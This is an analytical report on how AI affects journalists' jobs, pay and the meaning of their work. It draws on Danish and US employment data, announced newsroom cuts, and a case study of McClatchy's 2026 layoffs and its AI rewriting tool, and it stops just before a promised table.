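Exposure is the share of working hours spent on tasks that AI could take over or speed up. It is 82.5% for the sub-editor (33 of 40 hours) and 55% for the reporter (22 of 40). Counting tasks instead of hours would make the difference look much smaller, with four of six tasks exposed for the sub-editor (67%) and four of seven for the reporter (57%).

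The gap is much larger for tasks AI could take over. These fill 26 of the sub-editor's hours (65%) but only six of the reporter's (15%). This supports the German journalists' ranking, but the result depends heavily on how one classifies writing. If the newspaper has software draft the reporter's articles from her notes and she only checks them, her figure rises to 40%. If the council also publishes transcripts of its meetings, another five hours become exposed and her total exposure reaches 67.5%. A reporter who spent 30 hours a week rewording press releases and ten on the phone would have 75% of her week open to takeover, more than the sub-editor.

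Economists calculate exposure indices for whole occupations, so these reporters would usually all fall into one category. The example shows how much variation that can hide. The city hall reporter would also find other work more easily, because six free hours could go to more interviews. The sub-editor could fill her 26 free hours only if there were more articles to edit or she learned a different job.

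### Cuts to editing and production posts

The best-known announcement of cuts to desk-based posts came from Axel Springer, the German publisher of the tabloid *Bild*. In early 2023 its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, announced "significant" job cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration, according to Fortune (2023). On 19 June the company told staff by email that it would part with colleagues whose tasks would be replaced by AI "and/or processes in the digital world". DW reported that the email listed editorial directors, page editors, proofreaders, secretaries and photo editors as functions that would "no longer exist as they do today".

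Nearly all of these roles are desk-based, so the list fits the German journalists' ranking well. It is weaker evidence that AI cost people their jobs, because the phrase "and/or" makes it impossible to separate AI from other digital systems. *Bild* was also shrinking in print. Quartz reported that the paper would discontinue six of its 18 regional editions and close two-thirds of its regional offices. Closing an edition eliminates its page editors' jobs with or without software. In the email quoted in The Times of Israel's *German tabloid Bild to cut 200 jobs in digital shift*, management said it was abandoning products and ways of working that would "never again be profitable".

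The timing also suggests that the cuts were not simply a case of AI replacing staff. According to the memo quoted by Quartz, AI would "soon" be able to take over print layout completely, so the company was announcing cuts before the software could do that job. Two years later, three of the journalists in the German interviews described newsrooms still experimenting with automated print layout, though they worked at local papers, which may have been slower to automate than *Bild*.

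The cuts also affected some reporting. CNN's *Germany's biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs* reported that *Bild* planned to manage its regional reporters from Berlin. The newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine* gave the figure of about 200 jobs out of roughly 1,000, while Axel Springer would confirm only a number in the "low three-digit[s]". These reports cover the announcement, so they do not show how many people in the named roles eventually left or how much of their work software took over.

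For sub-editors and translators elsewhere, there is better evidence about the use of AI for their tasks than about job losses. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of British journalists used AI for translation at least monthly and 30% for grammar checking or copy-editing, compared with 22% for story research. A reporter who runs an article through AI before filing it has done some of the sub-editor's work. Lost work among translators is especially hard to track because newsrooms often use freelancers. When a newsroom stops commissioning a freelancer, nobody is laid off, so the losses could be substantial without appearing in any list of layoffs.

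## Job displacement: what counts, and what employment data show

A publisher that uses AI can dismiss employees, decline to replace people who leave, buy less from freelancers, or pay less for the same job. Journalists can also lose work because of AI at a publisher that has never bought AI software, because chatbots and search engines now answer questions that used to bring readers to news sites.

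Job displacement, in the strict sense, means that a person loses a post, or a post is never filled, because software does its tasks. Fewer commissions, lower pay and lost revenue fall outside this definition, but they belong in any account of how AI affects journalists' livelihoods, because a freelancer can lose half her income without losing a post.

Dismissals are the easiest form of job displacement to notice, and unfilled posts are much harder to see. If a sub-editor retires and the publisher uses software to write her headlines instead of advertising the job, the person who would have been hired never finds out. At the Danish company that planned to employ fewer student assistants, people who had not yet started would miss out on both the work and the training.

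Official job counts mostly miss lost commissions. A freelance writer who sold ten articles a month and now sells six at the same rate has lost 40% of her income, but is still counted as one self-employed journalist. Job counts also tend to miss lower pay, because the job still exists. A publisher might offer the next recruit less, arguing that checking a draft takes less skill than writing one, or freeze salaries while prices rise.

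### How AI answers cost jobs without automating any task

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether the old mill is going to be demolished. The chatbot answers from the local paper's article, and the person never visits the paper's website. The paper shows one less advertisement and loses a chance to sell a subscription. If this happens often enough, the paper can no longer afford the reporter who found out about the mill, even though no software can do her interviews and none of the newsroom's tasks have been automated.

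Publishers are losing visits from Google. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives figures for more than 2,500 news sites from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. In the year to November 2025, traffic from Google search fell by 33% and from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, by 21%. The Reuters Institute also surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who feared that search traffic would fall by 43% over the next three years.

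As a rough illustration, suppose a news site earns £1 million a year from advertising, in proportion to its visits, and gets 40% of those visits from Google search. If it lost a third of its search traffic, it would lose about 13% of all visits and £133,000 a year in revenue, enough to employ three reporters at £44,000 a year each.

The loss would be smaller at a newspaper that gets most of its revenue from loyal subscribers. AI answers probably explain only part of the fall. Traffic from Discover also dropped, even though readers don't use it to ask questions, so changes in what Google shows, or readers moving to video, may be partly responsible.

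This kind of loss also makes it less clear that desk-based staff are most at risk, because a budget shortfall threatens anyone on the payroll, not only the people whose tasks an AI tool can do, such as writing headlines.

### Would the post exist without the tool?

A job counts as lost to AI if it would still exist without the AI. The answer depends on which AI one imagines removing. If a sub-editor loses her job after her paper buys a headline tool, the comparison is with the same paper without the tool. If a reporter loses her job after AI in search engines cuts her paper's traffic, removing the newsroom's own software would make no difference, so the comparison is with a world where search engines still send readers to articles.

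A count of jobs lost to AI also depends on whether it tracks individual people or the total number of posts. Suppose falling advertising forces a paper to cut two of its ten journalists. Without AI it would cut two reporters, but because it has a headline tool, it cuts two sub-editors. Both sub-editors would have kept their jobs without the tool, but the paper employs eight journalists either way. A union that counts two jobs lost to AI and a publisher who denies that AI has reduced the size of the staff could both be right.

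Timing can also make it unclear how much job loss AI has caused. If a paper was going to close its production desk in 2028 and closes it in 2026 because software is ready, AI has ended those jobs two years early. Sometimes the software may even save jobs by cutting costs enough to keep a failing paper open, but those jobs wouldn't appear in any list of layoffs.

Researchers cannot observe the same newspaper both with and without an AI tool, so they compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not.

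### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, made this comparison for 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, including journalism. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people to take a survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. They asked whether workers used chatbots and whether employers encouraged it, then linked the responses to official monthly records of hours and earnings up to December 2024.

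Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If workplaces that encouraged chatbots grew by 3% after ChatGPT's launch and the others also grew by 3%, the estimated effect is zero, even if the first group was larger all along. This works only if the two groups would have changed alike without chatbots. The researchers checked whether the groups had followed similar paths before the launch, which would make this assumption more believable but could not prove it.

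The estimated effects were close to zero. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The researchers also tracked people who had worked there since before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left, and found no loss of hours. Chatbot users' earnings did not change relative to those of non-users, which is some evidence against pay cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard think that employers reorganised tasks without changing the total amount of labour.

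Hiring and departures were also similar in both groups. If the adopters had stopped replacing people who left, this study's payroll records would show fewer hires, whereas a list of layoffs would not include the unfilled posts.

This is strong evidence about exposed office work as a whole, but much weaker evidence about journalism. The official register lists only 325 of the respondents as journalists, little more than 1% of the total. If AI had cut hours by 10% at newsrooms that adopted it and had no effect on the other ten occupations, the overall average would have fallen by about 0.1%, counting every respondent equally. That is far too small a change for the study to detect. The paper's charts of results by occupation leave out journalists.

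The payroll records also exclude freelancers. The method compares adopters with non-adopters, so it misses anything that affects both equally. A newspaper loses search traffic whether or not its reporters use ChatGPT, so if AI answers had made every Danish publisher cut 5% of its staff, the estimated effect would be zero.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-adopters were small. Adopters' own results did not change, so there was little to spill over to competitors, and the 11 occupations together kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark. This argument is persuasive for effects that spread between employers. But AI answers come from technology companies outside the newsroom, and journalism is such a small occupation that a sharp fall in its employment would barely change the 20% share.

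### Fewer young workers

American payroll data look more worrying, at least for people starting out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose. These declines occurred in occupations where AI automated tasks, but not in those where it helped people do them.

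One would expect this if employers were leaving junior posts empty, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing experienced staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, including in journalism. But Denmark had only 532 journalists aged 22 to 25 in October 2022, so a few dozen people are enough to noticeably change the trend.

Their data showed that young workers had not disappeared from the workplaces that actually used AI, which the American study could not check. Even at the limit of the statistical uncertainty, encouraging chatbot use lowered the share of young workers at a workplace by no more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, so adoption could explain an overall fall of at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The actual fall was about 0.6 points, more than four times as large.

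Something else must explain most of it. The researchers mention the state of the economy and hiring freezes by employers who expected AI to matter later. Such a freeze would be hard to classify as displacement. If a newspaper stops hiring trainees because its owner expects AI agents to matter later, the case meets the counterfactual test, since the posts would exist without AI, but no software is doing the trainees' tasks.

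The decline may also have begun before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

Studies of exposed occupations that don't break results down by age disagree. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations and that unemployment barely changed. Dominski and Lee (2025) used AI models to score occupations' exposure based on their tasks, and found that rising exposure went together with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Unemployment is also a poor measure of the harm to newcomers, because a graduate who has never had a newsroom job does not count as an unemployed journalist.

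More recent official figures show falling employment in occupations exposed to AI, though not in all of them. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported on 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total American employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries and assistants, who benefit from a boom in healthcare, the other 17 lost 1.6%, for the second year in a row, according to the Daily Herald. Growth in that one occupation offset most of the decline in the others, and a combined figure like this could also obscure what is happening to journalists.

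### Official projections and exposure ratings

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* (August 2025) projects that American employment of journalists will fall from 49,300 in 2024 to 47,400 in 2034, a loss of 1,900 jobs, or 4%. The Bureau attributes the decline to falling advertising revenue and mergers between news organisations, without mentioning AI.

The Bureau projects a loss of 190 jobs a year and about 4,100 annual openings, all to replace people who leave. If employers left one in ten of those openings unfilled on top of the expected decline, the occupation would lose another 410 jobs a year without employers dismissing anyone. Over five years, these additional losses alone would exceed the decline the Bureau expects over ten.

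A year later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave AI a larger role in its *Employment Projections* (2026), which run to 2035. It warns that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in a broad group that includes the arts, design and media. It expects little or no change in employment for media and communication occupations as a whole.

These projections are poor evidence that AI's effect will be small, because they are partly based on that assumption. The Bureau projects past relationships forward and assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It adjusts for AI, but cautiously and only where it finds convincing evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists media among the groups where most of the resulting changes fall. The Bureau also acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results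 if technology advances much faster than in the past, which may already be happening in journalism.

The Bureau's pay figures show no sign of a cut. Journalists' median pay was $60,280 in May 2024 and $62,200 a year later, a rise of 3.2%, compared with 3.0% for all occupations. But the figures exclude the self-employed, and a median can rise without anyone getting a raise if newsrooms stop hiring beginners on low salaries.

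Alongside the 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics rated 831 occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure to AI compared with other occupations. The ratings combine five sources, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each source, took the median rank separately for the estimates and the usage records, and grouped occupations with similar results.

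Occupations with the same rating can have very different prospects. According to TechInformed, customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the very high category. The Bureau projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%.

The ratings have two other weaknesses that matter for newsrooms. Their estimates of what AI could do assume the technology of mid-2023 at the latest, and they treat each task as separate from the others. A sub-editor who has just read an article closely for legal problems may need only another minute to write the headline. Software that writes it for her saves that minute but not the time she spends reading.

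### What employers announce

The most recent evidence is *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), a running record of announced cuts in Britain and the United States, published by the British trade publication Press Gazette. The totals were about 6,000 in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025.

Announced cuts fell by about 43% over the two years in which generative AI spread through newsrooms, so it is unlikely that AI was already causing most of them. AI may still have had a smaller effect, because 2023 may have been an unusually bad year for other reasons, and the totals don't include unfilled posts or lost commissions.

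Several large employers made or proposed deep cuts in the first half of 2026. The *Washington Post* proposed cutting a third of its staff across the business, and the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* about 15%. The Associated Press reduced its editorial staff by 60 through buyouts and layoffs. The BBC planned to cut about 2,000 jobs, roughly one in ten, though it was unclear how many were in news. Future, a magazine publisher, proposed cutting 45 editorial posts at technology titles such as *Techradar* while creating 15 new roles. Counting only the cuts would overstate its net loss of 30 posts.

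Tobitt's overview gives the size of most of these cuts but includes little about their cause. An exception is Sherwood News, the media arm of the American finance company Robinhood, which lost at least three people in June. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on newsletters and on news inside Robinhood's app.

This explanation does not mention AI, but AI may still have played a part. Newsletters and apps reach readers directly, so a publisher might well turn to them after losing visitors from search engines. If that happened here, AI answers could have contributed to the cut. Or Robinhood, which was cutting 10% of staff across the company, may just have wanted a smaller media arm.

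Employers also have reasons not to be fully honest about why they cut jobs. An executive who wants to impress investors may credit AI with a cut that falling revenue made necessary, while one who is negotiating with a union may prefer not to mention AI. Stated reasons are useful mainly when other evidence supports them, such as evidence that software now does the work of the people who left.

Employers across the economy say AI has had little effect on their staffing so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) covers firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and Humlum and Vestergaard summarise its findings as widespread adoption with limited perceived impact on employment. These answers have some value, because managers know their own plans. But if software helps one sub-editor cope so well that a manager never considers hiring a second, the manager may not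 think of that as an effect of AI.

### Too small to see, or in the wrong place to be seen

The evidence seems to show that AI has so far had little effect on how many journalists have jobs. But journalists may already have lost a good deal of work to AI, either too recently for the data to show or among people the data leave out. The table shows how well each source could distinguish between these two possibilities.

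| Evidence | Latest data | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Freelancers, and losses that hit all publishers alike |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study | Mid-2025 | Freelancers, and whether employers used AI |
| US employment in 18 exposed occupations | May 2025 | Whether AI caused the changes |
| US median pay for journalists | May 2025 | The self-employed |
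| US exposure ratings | Mid-2023 for estimates, 2025 for usage | Any effect on jobs |
| Tobitt's record of job cuts | June 2026 | Unfilled posts and lost commissions |

Only the record of job cuts covers any of 2026, when agents began running whole news sites, and it ends in June. The other data describe the effects of earlier tools. The Danish results are good evidence that those tools did not lead employers to cut large numbers of office staff, but they are not evidence about agents.

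Payroll records capture the effect of leaving posts unfilled, and in Denmark, employers that encouraged chatbot use hired much as others did. This makes it less likely that AI has reduced employment there unnoticed through unfilled posts. The comparison could still miss an effect confined to small occupations such as journalism, or one caused by employers freezing recruitment whether or not they used AI. The decline in the number of young Danish journalists is consistent with either possibility, but also with an ordinary shortage of money.

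Hidden job losses are most plausible among freelancers. About 16% of American journalists, or nearly 8,000 people, were self-employed in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Publishers can cut their commissions without paying severance or attracting headlines, and translation and routine writing are among the tasks that software does best. The 11 freelancers in Holsbo and colleagues' study had seen no fall in demand, but the tools were weaker then. Annual figures on publishers' freelance spending would be far more informative than another survey of freelancers' worries.

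People who believe AI is removing newsroom jobs, but that the effect is too recent or too well hidden to appear in the data, should say what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise the claim can't be disproved. Denmark updates its payroll register continuously. If the 2026 records show that newsrooms using AI agents hire as many young journalists as newsrooms that do not, and if spending on freelancers does not fall, it will be hard to argue that newsroom software is removing jobs unnoticed. The effect of lost search traffic on jobs would need a separate test, such as whether publishers that depended heavily on Google have cut more staff than similar publishers that did not.

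## The McClatchy layoffs of 2026: can job cuts be attributed to AI?

National job counts cannot show why a particular publisher cut jobs. McClatchy, an American chain with 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, can be examined more closely because leaked recordings, memos and union contracts cover much of what it did in 2026. In spring it rolled out an AI tool that rewrites reporters' articles. In September it dismissed more than 90 unionised staff, and some of their colleagues suspect that the layoffs are connected to the tool.

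### The content scaling agent

The tool, which McClatchy calls a "content scaling agent", runs on Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* explains how it works, using screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting on 17 March. An editor enters the web address of one or more published McClatchy articles, picks up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The software writes a new version in the newspaper's house style. It can also turn the article into a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen for Google. McClatchy's rules require a person to review the result before publication.

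On 9 April, for example, the *Miami Herald* published a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales its customers had used to weigh themselves for decades. Eight days later, the paper ran a version that was 212 words long, including the AI disclaimer, and linked to the original.

The tool does no reporting, so the facts and quotations in its versions come from the reporter's article, but the reporter's style may be lost. In *WHAT WE'RE READING*, Phillips describes a Tacoma journalist who found a colleague's feature about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar republished in "choppy and charmless" prose, without the colleague's byline. In other cases, McClatchy wanted to keep the reporter's name. Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, told the March meeting that names showed "authority" to Google.

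Nelson argued that the tool finds new audiences and angles for reporting the company has already paid for. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," he told staff. Much of this was work that nobody had been doing. Few papers would pay someone to write a second and third version of a story about weighing scales, so not all of the tool's output was work taken from a person.

### Bylines, grievances and contracts

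On 27 March, 31 of the 35 union members at the *Sacramento Bee* told management that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories, as their contract allowed. Their reasons, reported in TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, were mostly about trust. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter who has interviewed victims of sexual assault, did not want to tell them that their stories might go into "a glorified chatbot". The paper's editor agreed to leave reporters' names off, but the company kept using their articles. "We have every right to use their work," said Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, according to TheWrap. Vetter also said that reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had put their names on the tool's stories because they had substantially reworked the drafts.

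Several unions then filed grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a union contract. The unions in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City filed first, and Columbia Journalism Review also reports grievances from the unions in Idaho and Washington State. They objected that McClatchy had introduced a major technology without the advance notice their contracts required, normally 30 days. Because the grievances were about notice, winning them all would not have protected anyone's job.

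Contracts negotiated that summer were meant to protect jobs. Journalists at four Washington papers and the *Idaho Statesman* went on strike for a day on 26 May, after a year of negotiations (OPB, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, 2026). By 30 June they had ratified a deal (Luchetta, *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal*, 2026). Under its terms, McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff, lower pay or reduce hours, and AI may not do union members' work without their direct control (Salish Current, *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike*, 2026).

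Journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania then won their first union contract, which lets them keep their names off AI-assisted stories without penalty. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* records that one of their organisers thanked McClatchy for bargaining in good faith.

### The September layoffs

On 10 September, about ten weeks after the Washington and Idaho deal, McClatchy dismissed more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. That was about 40% of its unionised staff according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), but about 30% according to the Associated Press report *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026). If 90 people were dismissed, these percentages imply about 225 and 300 union members respectively.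 The count of dismissals excludes editors outside the union and any cuts at McClatchy's 13 non-union papers, so the full number was probably higher.

Noveck reports that the *Miami Herald* cut 32 jobs by dismissing 28 people and leaving four posts empty. Lewis (2026), in *The really big story that eluded Miami’s biggest news team*, writes that 32 people lost their jobs, more than a third of the news staff, which seems to count the empty posts as dismissals. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* counts 20 union journalists and five managers, or roughly a quarter of the newsroom. Both shares would fit a newsroom of 95 people, where 25 is 26% and 32 is 34%. The difference between Noveck's 28 dismissals and the Review's 25 remains unexplained.

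The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten journalists and three editors, more than half its newsroom, according to Luchetta and Oppie (2026) in *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom*. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports the same losses, specifying that the paper cut ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving nine people. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ten of 22 union members lost their jobs, but 22 may be the size of the whole newsroom, since 18 reporters and four editors add up to the same number.

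### Which posts went

Many of the people McClatchy dismissed gathered news. The *Miami Herald* lost its city hall reporter and everyone covering neighbouring Broward County, and its Spanish-language sister paper, *El Nuevo Herald*, lost its entire writing staff. Tacoma no longer has a reporter assigned to city hall, the county government or local schools. In Kentucky, the *Lexington Herald-Leader* dismissed its city government reporter, according to WKYU (2026). The *Charlotte Observer* dismissed its only two investigative reporters, one of whom was also its only data reporter. *The McClatchy Massacre* (LoGiurato, 2026) describes how Amber Gaudet lost her job at the *Observer* hours after it published her investigation of a log-cabin company.

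McClatchy also cut some desk-based posts, including Miami's whole audience team and its only video producer. But the layoffs as a whole look very different from what the German local journalists expected when they told Cifliku and Heuer that desk-bound colleagues were more at risk.

The union's list of dismissed staff does not quite refute the idea that desk jobs are at greater risk. The staff who provided it wanted to show what readers would lose, so it may favour city hall reporters over page designers. It is also unclear how many reporters and desk staff the papers employed beforehand. If nine in ten staff were reporters before the layoffs, most of the people dismissed would be reporters even if desk staff faced twice the risk. Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, wrote in an internal memo that McClatchy had deliberately maintained its investment in local reporters for five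 years. If it was cutting other staff in those years, desk jobs may have gone first, leaving mainly reporters to cut in 2026.

Farmer also wrote that the company would keep investing in journalism that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate" and that involves sources, investigation and verification. Dismissing investigative reporters does not seem to serve that aim. McClatchy's explanation is that it measured the results of its spending on local news and found that too few subscribers cared. According to the memo, as reported in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026), consumer revenue fell 41% while spending on local news stayed flat.

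This position is at least coherent. A story can be nearly impossible to copy and still sell no subscriptions, and a company in trouble may only be able to afford stories that are both distinctive and popular. The union says an investigative reporter in Tacoma was told that "readers didn't care", which fits this reading.

Tofel (2026), in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, finds the explanation unconvincing. McClatchy dismissed sports, data, education, environment and local government reporters as well as investigative ones, and Tofel could not tell from this mix what the company thinks subscribers value. Flat spending was also a cut in real terms, because prices rose by a bit over 20% in those five years and the same money bought about 17% less. McClatchy had therefore tested whether readers would pay for a shrinking newspaper, which is not a fair test of whether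 they would pay for a good one.

### The November town hall

On 6 November, McClatchy executives told staff in an online meeting that the local journalism on which the company had built its business was no longer viable. Keierleber (2026) reports on the meeting in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, using audio obtained by Nieman Lab. In a year, the company had lost 17% of its paid digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors. In response, the executives proposed "Project Catalyst", which would put AI agents into daily work across the company. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, wanted the agents to take over "non-core as well as core functions".

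The plan includes four new websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. They cover crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport. Local news hardly came up, and Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington union, said journalists had wondered "why we were even invited".

McClatchy's debt payments already consume much of its profit, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The finance chief, Joe Settineri, compared the debt to a home loan: "we have to pay it down or you lose the house". Tony Hunter, the chief executive, argued that trusted local brands were still an advantage and that the market would keep rewarding credible content.

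### Would the posts exist without AI?

Whether McClatchy would have kept these jobs without AI depends on whether "AI" means the rewriting tool, the company's whole AI strategy, or the AI that now answers questions in search engines.

McClatchy would probably have cut most of these jobs even without the rewriting tool. The tool cannot cover a council meeting, and it has less to rewrite each time a reporter leaves. McClatchy has not said that software took over any of the jobs. An unnamed person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were not about AI, though someone in that position has reasons to deny a connection. Before the cuts, McClatchy had defended its use of AI by pointing out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. It would be unlikely to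 hire more reporters if it were planning to replace them with this tool.

Miami's audience team and video producer are the most likely exceptions. The tool writes video scripts and summaries for newsletters and social media, which overlap with their work. Evidence that editors now use it to do those people's work would make a good case that AI displaced them, but that case would cover far fewer than 90 jobs.

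McClatchy might have been more likely to keep the reporters if it had had no AI strategy at all. Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that the company had made "huge investments" in AI products, and that money could have paid reporters. In a written response that Mills Rodrigo obtained, McClatchy told the Idaho union that an inability to pay wages was not the reason for the layoffs. This suggests that the company could have kept the reporters but preferred to put its money elsewhere.

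The statement is weaker evidence than it sounds. A company may be able to pay a reporter without expecting the reporter's work to earn the money back. American labour law also gives employers a reason not to say they can't pay, because an employer that says so in wage bargaining may have to show the union its accounts. By November, Dorsey was telling staff that Project Catalyst could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat", which suggests the company had little money to spare.

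At the American median for journalists, $62,200 a year, 90 salaries come to about $5.6 million. If McClatchy spent much less than that on AI, cancelling the spending could not have saved every job. McClatchy might also have used the savings to pay lenders instead of keeping staff. Tofel points out that California's legislature had already passed a tax break worth roughly $325,000 a year for keeping the jobs McClatchy cut there, of which there were at least 18. That is about $18,000 a job, or 29% of a median salary. McClatchy could not rely on the money because the governor had not yet signed the bill, but it made the cuts without waiting for a decision.

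AI in search engines may have done more damage than anything McClatchy bought. AI answers are one plausible cause of the 39% fall in visitors, though the executives' figures do not separate them from other causes. If Tofel is right that the 41% fall in consumer revenue covers the past five years, that decline began before ChatGPT existed.

The layoffs may also have had little to do with AI. The Editor and Publisher column *Whither McClatchy, a once great newspaper company* suggests that Chatham Asset Management, the investment firm that owns the chain, may be preparing to sell it or break it up. An owner preparing to do so might want a smaller wage bill even if AI were not available.

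The evidence suggests that McClatchy cut jobs more because it had lost faith in local reporting than because it had found software to do it. Executives who believe that reporters lose money will cut them with or without AI. But AI did give McClatchy other material to fill its websites, which may have made the cuts earlier or deeper, even though an article about a health trend doesn't replace a city hall reporter's work. The detection company Originality.ai estimates that as much as 20% of what McClatchy's papers published in recent months may have been AI-generated, although such detectors are imprecise.

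### What "directly" leaves out

Lange's contract in Sacramento states that the introduction of AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. She told Columbia Journalism Review that the word "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room.

Suppose the *Bee* had an editor who spent all day summarising articles, and dismissed her once the tool could do it. That would be a direct result of AI, and the clause should protect her. If the company instead spends heavily on AI, runs short of money and dismisses a reporter whose stories attract few subscribers, AI contributed, but the company can truthfully give the reporter's low readership as the reason. The clause offers even less protection to a reporter who loses her job because AI answers have reduced the paper's traffic. Because the clause says "directly", the union has to show that AI was the immediate cause, and the employer holds the documents that might prove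 this. Without that word, the union could at least argue that the last two layoffs also broke the contract.

The Idaho and Washington contract is stronger because it bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff. Compliance can be checked after a layoff by looking at who or what now does the work. Bryan Clark, an opinion columnist whom the *Idaho Statesman* dismissed, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration "very quickly" if AI made up for the missing journalists. An outside arbitrator would then decide whether McClatchy had broken the contract, as happened in an earlier dispute over AI at *Politico*. No ruling on the McClatchy layoffs had come to light by early December 2026. Clark and his colleagues also hoped the company would bring people back.

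Even this stronger clause applies only if the work continues. The union would have a clear complaint if AI agents began writing up Tacoma's council meetings from transcripts, but not if the *News Tribune* simply stopped covering the council, because AI would not have replaced anyone.

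## What makes journalists' work meaningful

A journalist whose contract protects her from being replaced by AI can still stop caring about her work. Work is meaningful when the person doing it finds it worthwhile, both for what it requires of them and for what it does for others. Because this is the worker's own judgement, two sub-editors with identical duties can disagree about whether their work is meaningful, and the same sub-editor can find the work worthwhile one day and pointless the next.

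### Satisfaction, security and status

Job satisfaction is how content someone is with a job as a whole, including pay, hours and colleagues. Software that lets a sub-editor go home at five instead of seven may make her more satisfied without making her work more worthwhile. A reporter who spends months interviewing bereaved families may find the work meaningful and also be miserable. Holsbo and colleagues' finding that AI had raised job satisfaction for more Danish journalists than it had lowered it for is therefore only weak evidence about how AI affects the meaning of their work.

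Job security is how likely someone is to keep their job. People who have lost a job can still find the work meaningful, as did many of the former newspaper journalists interviewed in *Perceiving Fixed or Flexible Meaning* (Jiang and Wrzesniewski, 2023).

Professional status belongs more to an occupation than to the individuals in it. *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* uses the sociologist Andrew Abbott's term "jurisdiction" for a profession's claim to control certain kinds of work. It recommends that journalists defend their claim by building professional ideals into algorithms, changing what journalism schools teach and taking back specialised work. These measures could succeed and still leave individual journalists worse off. For example, if the law required a trained journalist to approve every AI-written article, the occupation's status would rise, but many journalists would spend their days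 approving articles instead of writing them.

In a survey of journalists in Denmark, Møller and colleagues asked separately whether AI would take the respondent's job, take away enjoyable tasks, make the job more boring and make it less meaningful. Worries about job security and meaning still tended to go together. The journalists keenest to entertain their audience feared more for their jobs. They also feared more for the meaning of their work, as did those who wanted to mobilise people for a cause. Those who saw themselves as watchdogs or detached observers put more emphasis on ethical and practical problems.

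### The job characteristics model

The best-known account of what makes a job worth doing is the job characteristics model, which American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham set out in 1976. According to *Pengaruh Artificial Intelligence*, Anwar's thesis on Indonesian journalists and AI, Hackman and Oldham thought earlier theories had little evidence and were vague about which situations make people react differently to their work. Their model instead describes any job by five characteristics, which workers rate from 1 to 7.

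The table applies the model to an invented sub-editor. At first she edits reporters' articles. Then her paper buys software that turns reporters' notes into edited articles with headlines, and her job becomes checking each draft against the notes and approving or rejecting it.

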